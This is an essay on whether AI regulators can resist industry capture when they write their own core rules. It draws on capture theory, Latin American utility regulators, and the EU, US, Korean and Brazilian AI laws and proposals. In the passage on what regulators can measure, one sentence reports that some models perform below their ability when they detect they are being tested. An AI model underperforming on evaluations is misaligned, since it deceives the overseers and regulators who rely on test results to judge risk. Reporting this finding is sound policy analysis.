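# Can a New AI Regulator Resist Capture When It Writes Its Own Core Rules?

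## What capture is, and why delegated rules raise the question

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea from the history of American railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. Since about 2023, capture has also become a common worry about artificial intelligence, as governments have begun to pass AI laws and set up authorities to enforce them.

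Many of these laws and proposals state a broad aim and leave the authority to work out the detail. Suppose a statute orders a new authority to "require audits" of "high-risk" AI and defines neither term. The authority's staff must then decide whether an audit means an outside team with access to a model's inner workings or a form the developer fills in about itself. They must also decide whether "high-risk" covers a program that screens job applicants, a general-purpose chatbot, both or neither. Their answers will bind companies as firmly as the statute does. Such binding requirements are called delegated rules, and they are common in fields from food to banking. They raise the question of capture because the people who know most about what an audit could examine, and what it would cost, usually work for the companies that would be audited.

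### From Stigler to a usable definition

The modern literature starts with *The theory of economic regulation*, in which the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) proposed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He was disputing the view that regulation exists to protect the public. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed) or fix prices. Control over entry mattered most in his account, because newcomers soon dilute a cash subsidy. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost the public about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refiner.

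Stigler's best-known test concerned the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had adopted by the early 1930s. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways hauled freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads could bear the load. Across the 48 states, all three factors had the effect he expected on the limits for four-wheel trucks, and together they accounted for about half the variation. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to mean much. The influence of the railways was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where trucks could carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

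Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though nearly everyone now cites it for the idea. An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, marked the article's fiftieth anniversary by listing its weaknesses, the first being that Stigler overclaims. His truck study supports this criticism, because one of the three forces in his own equation is the public interest, in the form of concern about road damage.

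Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) defines capture broadly and narrowly. In the broad sense, it is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. A drawback of the broad definition is that it doesn't require harm, so a good law that a company lobbied for would count as captured.

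Carpenter and Moss closed that gap in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as regulation moving, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers the writing of a law as well as its enforcement. It also covers industries that want more regulation, as Stigler's did to keep out competitors, and industries that want less. Carpenter and Moss think companies in recent decades have more often wanted less. They call it corrosive capture when regulators weaken rules, or leave them unenforced, at the industry's instigation. An audit requirement that a questionnaire can satisfy would be an example if companies had worked to bring it about.

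### What a claim of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for anyone who alleges capture. First, the accuser must say what the public interest was in that case, in a form that evidence or argument could refute. Second, the accuser must show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. Third, the accuser must prove that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

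Most accusations of capture fail to prove action because people treat motive as proof of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways. He predicted that the older the Commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since. As Carpenter and Moss observe, it shows what one man with a stake in the matter expected, but gives no direct evidence of what the Commission did.

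An industry's support for a rule is also weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss, following the economist Roger Noll, point out that every regulation shifts money from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some. An industry may benefit by mistake or coincidence, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They give the example of the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large mills stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had met it, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but American rules are hard to change in any case, and this one may simply have had broad public support.

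The suspicion of capture proved wrong in one early radio case. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and historians long attributed the refusal to established stations that wanted to keep rivals off the air. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, reports that Moss and Jonathan Decker searched the record and found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had backed the decision.

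The same caution applies to an AI authority that adopts the largest developer's existing test procedure as its audit standard. The developer will be pleased, since its costs stay the same while its smaller rivals' costs rise. But the procedure may also be the best in existence. To tell whether the authority chose it for its quality or because of the developer's influence, one would need the drafts, the meeting records and the alternatives staff rejected.

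Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. In simplified form, capture is weak if a regulation's benefits still exceed its costs after subtracting the loss that capture inflicts, and strong if that loss leaves the public worse off than with no regulation. Suppose an audit rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $40 million. If lobbying dilutes it until it prevents only $70 million, the public is still $30 million a year better off than with no rule, so the capture is weak. If the diluted rule prevents only $30 million, the public loses $10 million a year and the capture is strong. Because the test depends on outcomes rather than the regulator's motives, even a rule that officials wrote entirely to please the industry could count as weakly captured.

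Weak capture calls for repairing the regulation, while strong capture justifies abolishing it or starting afresh, as the US government did with the Minerals Management Service, its offshore oil regulator, after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. But their cases are mostly American agencies protected by courts, a press and settled procedures, and a new AI authority may have less protection. Moss and Carpenter also concede that their demanding standard of proof will miss some real cases.

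### How AI companies influence policy

The fullest study of the channels of industry influence on AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This test is slightly looser than Carpenter and Moss's because it does not require separate proof of intent. The researchers drew up a list of 15 channels from the social science literature. In January and February 2024, they asked AI policy experts which of these mattered most at the time, in 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mainly in the United States, with three from the European Union and one from Britain. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

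Some channels involve direct contact, such as lobbying, or deliberate delay. Others affect officials' incentives, the information they receive, or their beliefs about whom to trust. Companies can also reach officials indirectly, through academics, journalists, auditors and the bodies that write technical standards. The table lists the channels for which Wei and colleagues report a count in their text.

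| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Money and computing power steer research that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
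| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content or host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, hospitality, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall a committee or file repeated challenges | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies flood officials with similar submissions | 1 |

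Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak AI rules or none, the opposite of Stigler's concern. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One economist thought regulatory entry barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, so that rivals would have to meet the same standard.

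The staffer also said that companies prefer to fight over technical detail, and compared the experience to arguing with the military about its own statistics. This is perhaps the study's most telling remark for delegated rules, since the meaning of "audit" is that kind of detail. Civil society organisations with a stake in the outcome drop out one by one once the discussion turns to engineering.

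Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time. The counts cover only what well-placed people noticed, and the sample was small and not random. The researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. More important, no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the experts were describing pressure on legislators. Procedural obstruction came up only once, but this is little evidence about an authority that has rules to obstruct. Opinions were split on the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, but several experts expected it to grow as soon as there were rules to interpret.

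A newer survey, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked at press coverage instead. It sorted corporate influence into 27 patterns and found 249 instances in 100 articles from 2023 to 2025. The articles clustered around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, when lobbying was intense and one would expect to find the most attempts at influence. The survey is good evidence that such attempts are frequent, but it doesn't show how many succeeded.

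### The case for and against delegation

Legislatures have decent reasons to leave the definitions to an authority. Few legislators know how to test a model, and a definition that fits this year's systems may miss next year's. An authority can hire specialists, question companies and revise its rules without a new act. The argument from speed is weaker than the argument from expertise, at least in the United States. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how layers of procedure have made American rulemaking so slow that agencies often avoid it and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which outsiders find harder to follow.

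Writing the detailed rules into the statute would not stop companies from influencing them either. Stigler's own examples, truck weight limits and occupational licences, were mostly the work of state legislatures. Dickinson gives a similar account of California's 2018 privacy act, which legislators based partly on lobbyists' language and passed in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure.

One problem with delegation is that the rules get little public scrutiny. Legislators vote in public and face elections, but agency staff decide what counts as an audit in documents that few people read besides the companies concerned. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* makes the economic argument that regulators act on behalf of the public but have incentives of their own, which firms can influence. Carpenter and Moss add that when rules weaken inside an agency, they do so without voters' express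 approval, and often because the agency has become more independent of the legislature. This finding is uncomfortable because independence is the usual prescription against capture.

Dickinson thinks AI increases the risk of capture because officials may have too few machine learning specialists, and even good specialists will not know how a given firm tunes its systems in use or weighs one risk against another, so officials ask the firms. He would rely on courts and general law, and legislate for AI rarely. But the absence of rules can itself be what an industry has lobbied for, and most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that outcome.

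The EU has already faced a version of this problem with its AI Act, which sets duties for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different uses. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the concept entered the legislation late and its provisions stayed underspecified. Much of the detail went into a Code of Practice, which industry participation significantly shaped. That influence is not yet capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because one would still have to show that the Code moved away from the public interest because companies pushed it there. Public consultation is the usual safeguard, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether comments change rules.

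An open-ended mandate gives companies more to lobby over, and it also makes it harder to show that the lobbying did damage, a problem that gets less attention. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one way around the vagueness of "the public interest" is to use the statute's intent as the benchmark, and to call it capture when special interests pull policy away from that intent. This works well if the statute is specific, but almost any list of systems is consistent with a statute that refers only to "high-risk" systems. Common opinion doesn't supply a clear benchmark either. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only the prevention of harm had wide support.

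### When the government is the problem

Governments, like companies, may want to bend a regulator's decisions to their own ends. When a government does this for short-term gain, it is called political interference. An authority that can define "high-risk" could put an unfriendly company's product in the strictest class, or spare a friendly one. Dickinson lists this kind of selective enforcement among the main dangers of laws written for a particular technology.

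The effect of politics on enforcement can be measured. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of American mine-safety regulation by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees changed what the regulator did, beyond any influence from the mining companies. Not every such change is interference, since voters may have chosen a government because it promised to enforce the law differently. Financial regulation is also subject to such swings. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that the United States tightened its framework for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023, and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change.

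Interference and capture can also reinforce each other. A company that fails to persuade the authority may have more success with the minister. Protecting the authority's staff from ministers closes that route, but it also removes a check on staff who have grown too close to the companies.

### The Latin American record

Latin America has the most experience with new regulators in unsettled conditions. From about 1990, governments there sold state companies in electricity, gas, water and other services, and set up agencies to oversee the buyers. *‘Antifragile’ regulators for developing countries?* (Ferro and Roitman, 2023) describes the model as private provision under an independent public regulator, which most countries copied from Britain. Chile had started earlier, at about the same time as Britain. Elsewhere, governments often sold the companies as much because they were short of money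 and their economies were unstable as to improve service.

The agencies were meant to reassure investors by setting tariffs independently of the government and under published rules. A company cannot take its water pipes away once it has laid them, so a government facing angry customers has a strong incentive to hold prices below cost. Investors who foresee this stay away or ask for a higher return. In countries where governments had a history of breaking promises, the agencies had to build their credibility from nothing.

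On paper, the agencies had their own funding, expert staff and protection from politicians. But Ferro and Roitman report that some governments appointed former public servants, politicians or managers with no experience of regulation, which was new to everyone. The agencies had to regulate Suez, Repsol, Endesa and British Gas, which had dealt with regulators in several countries and knew far more about the business. Argentina's government kept the power over licences that Britain had given to its regulators. Appeals often went to a ministry, which was a party to the contract in dispute.

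Ferro and Roitman count Chile, Brazil and Colombia among the successes, and Argentina, Venezuela and Bolivia among the failures. In Argentina the agencies lost much of their autonomy, and Bolivia eventually replaced them with new bodies. The successes coincided with economic stability and democracy, although Ferro and Roitman know of no formal analysis that establishes even a strong correlation. Governments caused most of the failures they describe, so it is a mistake to cite the Latin American cases simply as examples of captured agencies. They show at least as much about political interference as about capture.

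Still, the comparison with AI is close enough to be useful. An AI authority will also be new and thinly staffed, it will face large international firms that know the subject better, and its powers may change with the next election. Few other regions have tried the same institutional design in so many countries at once, with such different results.

The comparison has limits. Latin American governments made their regulators independent largely to protect investors from the state, but an AI authority must also protect the public from the firms. Legal independence from ministers does little to protect the authority from a company that supplies most of its information. A water company is also a local monopoly whose customers and pipes stay within the regulator's reach, while AI developers compete with one another, serve users across borders and can withhold a product from a country whose rules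 they dislike.

The greatest difference between regulating electricity and regulating AI is what the regulator can measure. An outsider can compare an electricity tariff with the cost of supply, or count the hours without power. AI risks are harder to measure. Mehta reports that reliable testing has become harder as models have advanced, and that some models perform below their ability when they detect that they are being tested. Overcharging for electricity eventually shows up in bills, but if companies persuade an authority to define "high-risk" too narrowly, the systems left out may go unexamined for years, with no figure for what a better definition would have caught.

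## Deciding what the law fixes and who fills in the rest

A legislature that wants to regulate AI has to decide how much to settle in the statute and who will settle the rest. It can write the detail into law, down to which systems count as high-risk and what an auditor must examine. It can state a broad aim and leave everything else to an agency. It can rely on a private body, either a standards institute or a self-regulatory organisation that an industry runs or funds and that enforces rules under government supervision. Or it can delegate within limits by fixing the aims, listing factors the agency must weigh, setting deadlines and providing a default rule that applies if the agency misses them. Most laws mix these methods, and the mix matters for capture because companies will try to influence whoever writes the rules.

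### How much discretion a country can afford

The best-known argument for limiting a regulator's discretion comes from Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), which compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and Britain. They asked what persuades private companies to invest in networks that a government could later exploit by holding down prices. They found that very different regulatory systems could attract investment if the law limited what the regulator could decide, those limits were hard to change, and some institution, usually the courts, would enforce them.

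Britain could give its regulator a good deal of discretion because the regulator worked through licences, which it could amend only with the company's consent or after a reference to the competition authority, and nobody doubted that the courts would uphold them. In a country where one president or party controls the legislature and the courts are weak, a discretionary regulator offers little assurance, since the government can pressure it or rewrite its powers. Levy and Spiller concluded that such a country may need a rigid rule that is hard to change, written into something like a detailed statute or a contract. Chile's telephone law, for instance, required officials to calculate prices every five years from the costs of an efficient model company.

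Jamaica tried both regulatory discretion and a fixed rule. From 1966 a commission with wide discretion set telephone prices, but its relations with the telephone company broke down, and the government took the company over in 1975. When the government sold it again in the late 1980s, it wrote a guaranteed return of 17.5 to 20 per cent on shareholders' equity into the licence. Investment recovered, but the guarantee was very generous to the company and gave it little reason to cut its costs. A rule that ministers can't easily change protects against interference, but it can also make early capture permanent if it favours the industry.

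Levy and Spiller's reasoning applies only partly to AI. A new authority in a country with weak checks will face pressure from ministers and companies, and the fewer open questions it has to decide, the less they can gain by pressuring it. But Chile could write its method for setting telephone prices into law because an outsider can estimate what a telephone network costs, and nobody has a comparable formula for how dangerous an AI model is.

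A legislature can fix everything around the measurement, including who may carry out an audit, what access the auditor gets, who sees the report and by what date, and a minimum list of uses that are always high-risk. Unlike technical definitions, these rules don't go out of date when a new kind of model appears. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, gives an example of an outdated definition in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many legal thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and would have missed them even though they were plainly among the most advanced.

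### Controlling an agency through procedure

Delegation also lets an agency undo a compromise between legislators, as Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explain in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). To apply their argument to AI, suppose the strictness of an audit rule could be scored from 0 to 10. The lower house wants a 4, the upper house wants a 7, and they compromise on 6. If the agency then writes a rule that scores 4.5, the upper house would vote to restore the 6, but the lower house would refuse because 4.5 is closer to the 4 it wanted. For the same reason, the two houses could not agree to change any rule that scores between 4 and 7.

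Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift. It gives a company that loses an argument in the legislature a chance to win it at the agency, with little risk that the legislature will reverse the result.

McCubbins and his colleagues argued that because punishing an agency after it acts is slow and expensive, legislators control it in advance through procedure. If the agency must publish a draft and take comments, it can't present a finished policy before opponents have heard of it. The comments show legislators who objects, and the delay gives them time to step in.

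The burden of proof matters even more. American law requires a drug company to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and a decade later it had restricted very few of the tens of thousands on the market. An AI statute could treat any system used in hiring or medicine as high-risk until its developer shows otherwise. If the statute put the burden on the authority, a thinly staffed office would have to prove that each product was high-risk over the objections of the company that built it.

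If AI companies dominate the drafting of a statute, however, its procedures may keep them dominant. McCubbins and his colleagues expected legislators to use procedure to "stack the deck" for the groups that had backed the law, so that the agency would go on serving them without further instruction. The evidence that deck-stacking works is mixed. Steven Balla tested the idea in 1998 on Medicare's fee schedule for doctors, and found little sign that the comment process tilted decisions toward the doctors Congress had meant to favour.

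### When legislators write long statutes

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan asked when legislators limit officials' discretion. They reasoned that extra words on the same subject mostly narrow what officials may do, so they used the length of statutes to measure discretion. They studied American states' laws on Medicaid (the health programme for people on low incomes) and labour laws in parliamentary democracies. Legislators wrote longer laws when they disagreed with the executive that would carry them out. In the American states, this effect was clearest where the legislature had the staff and time to write detailed laws. Legislators wrote shorter laws when they had other ways to control officials, such as a power to veto regulations.

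These findings suggest that Levy and Spiller's advice is hard to follow, because countries with weak checks most need tight statutes but often have the legislatures least able to write them. AI makes this harder, since even rich legislatures employ few people who know how to test a model. A legislature that can't write a tight statute may delegate heavily to an executive it distrusts, or accept drafting help from the companies. Length is probably also a cruder measure for AI statutes than for Medicaid statutes, since an AI statute can be long because of its exemptions.

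### Delegating within limits

Fixed aims and mandatory factors give courts and critics a standard for judging a rule, which a bare reference to "high-risk" does not. Suppose a statute tells the authority to classify systems by the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and their ability to avoid it, and to publish its finding on each. If the authority left hiring software out of the high-risk category, it would have to explain why in writing, so a company lobbying for the omission would need to offer reasons the authority could publish.

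Agencies often miss deadlines, so the US Congress has sometimes added a default that applies if the agency does nothing. American lawyers call this a hammer. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the standards were not ready by fixed dates, burying untreated waste would become illegal. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the regulator's proposed rules would become final if it missed its deadline.

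The rule that applies by default until the authority writes its own determines who gains from delay. If developers owe no audit until the authority defines one, each month of consultation saves them money. If the statute instead requires an outside team with full access to the model until the authority writes something better, developers have a reason to want the rule finished. But an authority rushing to meet a deadline may adopt the first workable draft, and the largest developer is the most likely to have one, so the deadline should leave enough time for someone outside the industry to write a competing draft.

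In the United States, Congress also has to say openly that it is delegating, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wrote only "high-risk AI", judges would decide what the phrase meant. If it wrote "high-risk AI, as the commission defines it by rule", a court would check only that the commission stayed within its bounds and reasoned properly. Vagueness therefore no longer gives an American agency much room, because it moves the decision to the courts, where a company with good lawyers can afford to wait.

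### What five AI laws settle and leave open

| Law | Stage | What the text fixes | What it leaves open, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties start in stages | Banned practices; a list of high-risk uses; fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | The European Commission can amend the list; standards bodies write the technical detail; a Code of Practice covers general-purpose models |
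| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Which developers must comply; a duty to publish a safety framework; 15 days to report a serious incident | Developers write their own frameworks; a state department can only recommend new definitions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as California, with 72 hours to report an incident | Developers write their own frameworks; an office in the Department of Financial Services can add rules |
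| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Fields in which AI counts as "high-impact"; notice to users of generative AI | Presidential decree sets the computing threshold and can add fields; the science ministry issues guidelines and rules on single cases |
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024; still a bill | Banned uses; rights of people affected; criteria for high risk; fines up to R$50 million or 2% of Brazilian revenue | The regulator applies the criteria, can waive some duties and can demand an outside check in some sectors |

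The EU's law comes closest to delegation within limits. The Commission can add or remove high-risk uses only after weighing criteria in the Act, and the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change within three months. Huber and Shipan argue that this kind of veto makes legislators willing to delegate.

The Act also has a default of sorts: if the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself. But it doesn't have to, and when the standards ran late, it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties. This was partly practical, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Still, the companies whose experts help write the standards stood to gain time from the delay, and a strict default would have removed that incentive. The Act also lets a provider decide for itself that a system used in a listed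 field poses no significant risk, as long as it documents its reasons.

California and New York leave the central question, how safe is safe enough, to the developer. There is no official to capture on that question, because the company writes the rule and the state can penalise it for breaking it. Having to publish the rule restrains the company somewhat, but the penalty also gives it a reason to promise less. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have created a state board to help decide which models the law covered, but the governor vetoed it, and the state's current law, SB 53, has no such board. New York's office has more room to tighten the rules, so it is also a more natural target for lobbying.

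South Korea relies most on the executive. The government can change the computing threshold by decree, without a vote in parliament, so the threshold is easy to update but also easy to bend. A company unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the ministry to decide, and the public has little occasion to follow these small decisions.

### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's bill would regulate AI in a country whose older agencies count among the region's successes. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison of the Senate text with the European one by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, traces the bill's history to 2021, when the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a lighter AI bill that civil society groups and legal scholars criticised as weak on fundamental rights. The Senate then appointed a commission of jurists, whose draft became PL 2338/2023. The Senate approved that bill by a symbolic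 vote on 10 December 2024.

The Senate text delegates tightly in some places and loosely in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, a comparison of bills in six countries, counts at least ten criteria in the text for classifying a system as high-risk, including whether it endangers health and whether its opacity would impair oversight. The data protection authority (ANPD) would have power to issue binding rules and would coordinate a national system of sector regulators, a cooperation council and a committee of specialists.

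The bill would also let the authority decide when to relax or waive some duties, according to a company's place in the supply chain. This power has sensible uses, since a small firm that adapts another company's model can't document how the other company trained it. But the power can only loosen duties, and companies will be the ones asking for waivers. A legislature worried about capture could require the authority to publish each waiver with its reasons and an expiry date.

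According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, ministries have a larger role elsewhere in the region. Under Chile's bill, a technical council that advises the science ministry would identify high-risk systems. Peru passed the region's first AI law, a brief one, and put its list of high-risk uses in draft implementing regulations. Such a list is easier to correct than a statute, but also easier for the next government to cut. Similarly, Argentina set up its telephone regulator by presidential decree in 1990, so a later decree could alter it.

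Brazil's constitution also limits what its legislature may decide. Only the executive can propose a law that creates or expands administrative bodies, so the Senate may have made its bill invalid by giving the ANPD new powers. In December 2025 President Lula sent Congress a separate bill to fix the defect, No. 6237/2025 according to MLex's *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*. The Chamber has to combine the two bills.

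The Chamber's vote on the bill has been delayed repeatedly. According to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) by TozziniFreire, another law firm, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with the bill's rapporteur on a final report on 19 May 2026 and a vote on 27 May. Neither happened. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week and said it depended on an understanding with the Senate, O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

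The elections did not immediately break the deadlock. On 5 November, eleven days after the presidential run-off, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described the AI bill as being in the Chamber. In early December the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules and now goes to the Senate (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026).

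The AI bill is delayed partly because it tries to settle so much. Barbieri Advogados lists copyright in training data, credit scoring, liability, labour protections and the ANPD's role among the disputed points, and companies, unions and artists have lobbied on them. The bill must go back to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. A shorter law with firmer limits on the regulator might have passed by now, though it would have moved many of the same disputes to the ANPD.

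Brazil's data protection law dates from 2018. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, began work in 2020 and issued its first significant sanction in 2023. Based on that timeline, Barbieri Advogados expects no meaningful enforcement of an AI law until 2030 or later.

Meanwhile, sector regulators have written AI rules without instructions from Congress. The telecommunications agency adopted eight binding principles in 2025. TozziniFreire also describes a 2026 resolution in which the Federal Council of Medicine defined AI as a support tool, reserved the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to physicians, and barred AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. Doctors elect the Council. The rule may well be medically sound, but it is also the kind of rule one would expect from Stigler's work on occupational licensing. Leaving a gap in the statute doesn't prevent rules, and it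 gives interested parties more freedom to write them.

### The American argument of 2026

The US Congress has yet to choose a regulatory model, so the executive branch has improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites this as what happens when a government relies on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A company in Anthropic's position can't point to a rule it has met.

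The simplest alternative is a new agency. In September, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, sketched one in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). Its five members would make rules after public comment and subject to judicial review, investigate companies, demand regular reports and impose civil penalties. The commission would also have emergency powers and might have to publish a report on risks within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein calls his notes tentative and leaves open whether the commission should license models or take its funding from the industry. In McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's terms, he relies almost entirely on procedure. He says little about which systems the commission must cover, so its members would have to write the definitions and face the lobbying over them.

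Ramzanali and Lenhart want an agency with a wider remit, one that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They argue that a law aimed at a few leading developers would leave most of the problem unaddressed, because AI depends on cloud computing, search engines, app stores and data brokers, which Congress never properly regulated.

Opponents of a new agency cite the risk of capture as a reason not to create one. Writers for the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group that takes no position itself, argued in 2023 that agencies that write rules for a single industry run the highest risk of capture, partly because agency and industry share an interest in avoiding disruption. They expected established developers to help write the first rules and use them to raise their rivals' costs. An agency covering every use of AI would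 avoid the single-industry problem, they argued, but would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. The writers preferred to strengthen the agencies that already oversee medicine, transport and other fields.

The essay cites no study for its ranking of agencies, but the ranking is plausible. Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency overseeing one industry depends on that industry for its survival and hears from few opposing interests. The offshore oil regulator that the US government abolished after the Deepwater Horizon spill fits his account.

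The wider remit that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose is a weaker answer to the objection than it seems, because Google and Microsoft are prominent in most of the markets it would add. Jurisdiction over the businesses that use AI, as well as those that build it, might help. Banks and hospitals want developers to carry the liability and disclose more, and they can afford lawyers to argue for it.

However, a broad remit does not protect a regulator from governments. Bolivia's regulatory system of the 1990s covered electricity, telecommunications, hydrocarbons, transport and water under a single general superintendency, and a later government still dismantled it. Relying on existing agencies, as the Federalist Society writers prefer, also leaves a gap, because a medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool but no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before someone puts it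 to a particular use.

Other proposals rely on private bodies. Ball would have the government authorise several, which would compete to certify developers against a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. He argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach is best, so the law should allow several at once. He would also regulate companies instead of individual models, since models change almost weekly.

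The obvious objection is that developers would pick the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend largely on whether the government would withdraw approval from a certifier that the largest companies had chosen. The protection from lawsuits attracts developers only if courts would otherwise hold them liable, which is uncertain.

The proposal with the most support among AI companies is a single self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya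 Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that the idea of a national AI regulator was flawed. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy consider the proposed form reasonable but the details undecided. Industry funding reminds them of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Companies now decide release by release whether to give testers access. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but its public members can still develop conflicts of interest over the years.

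Their most useful recommendation for delegated rules is to separate writing standards from testing models, and to keep industry money away from the people who define "safe" and "tested". Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools. This protects the definitions, although the people qualified to write them would still come largely from the industry.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, replied for the Roosevelt Institute in September with lessons from financial crises. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote the view that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. They add that FINRA enforces securities laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An AI version would have no comparable body of law to enforce. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial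 regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC supervision.

American constitutional law supports the same conclusion. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may exercise government power only under an agency's supervision.

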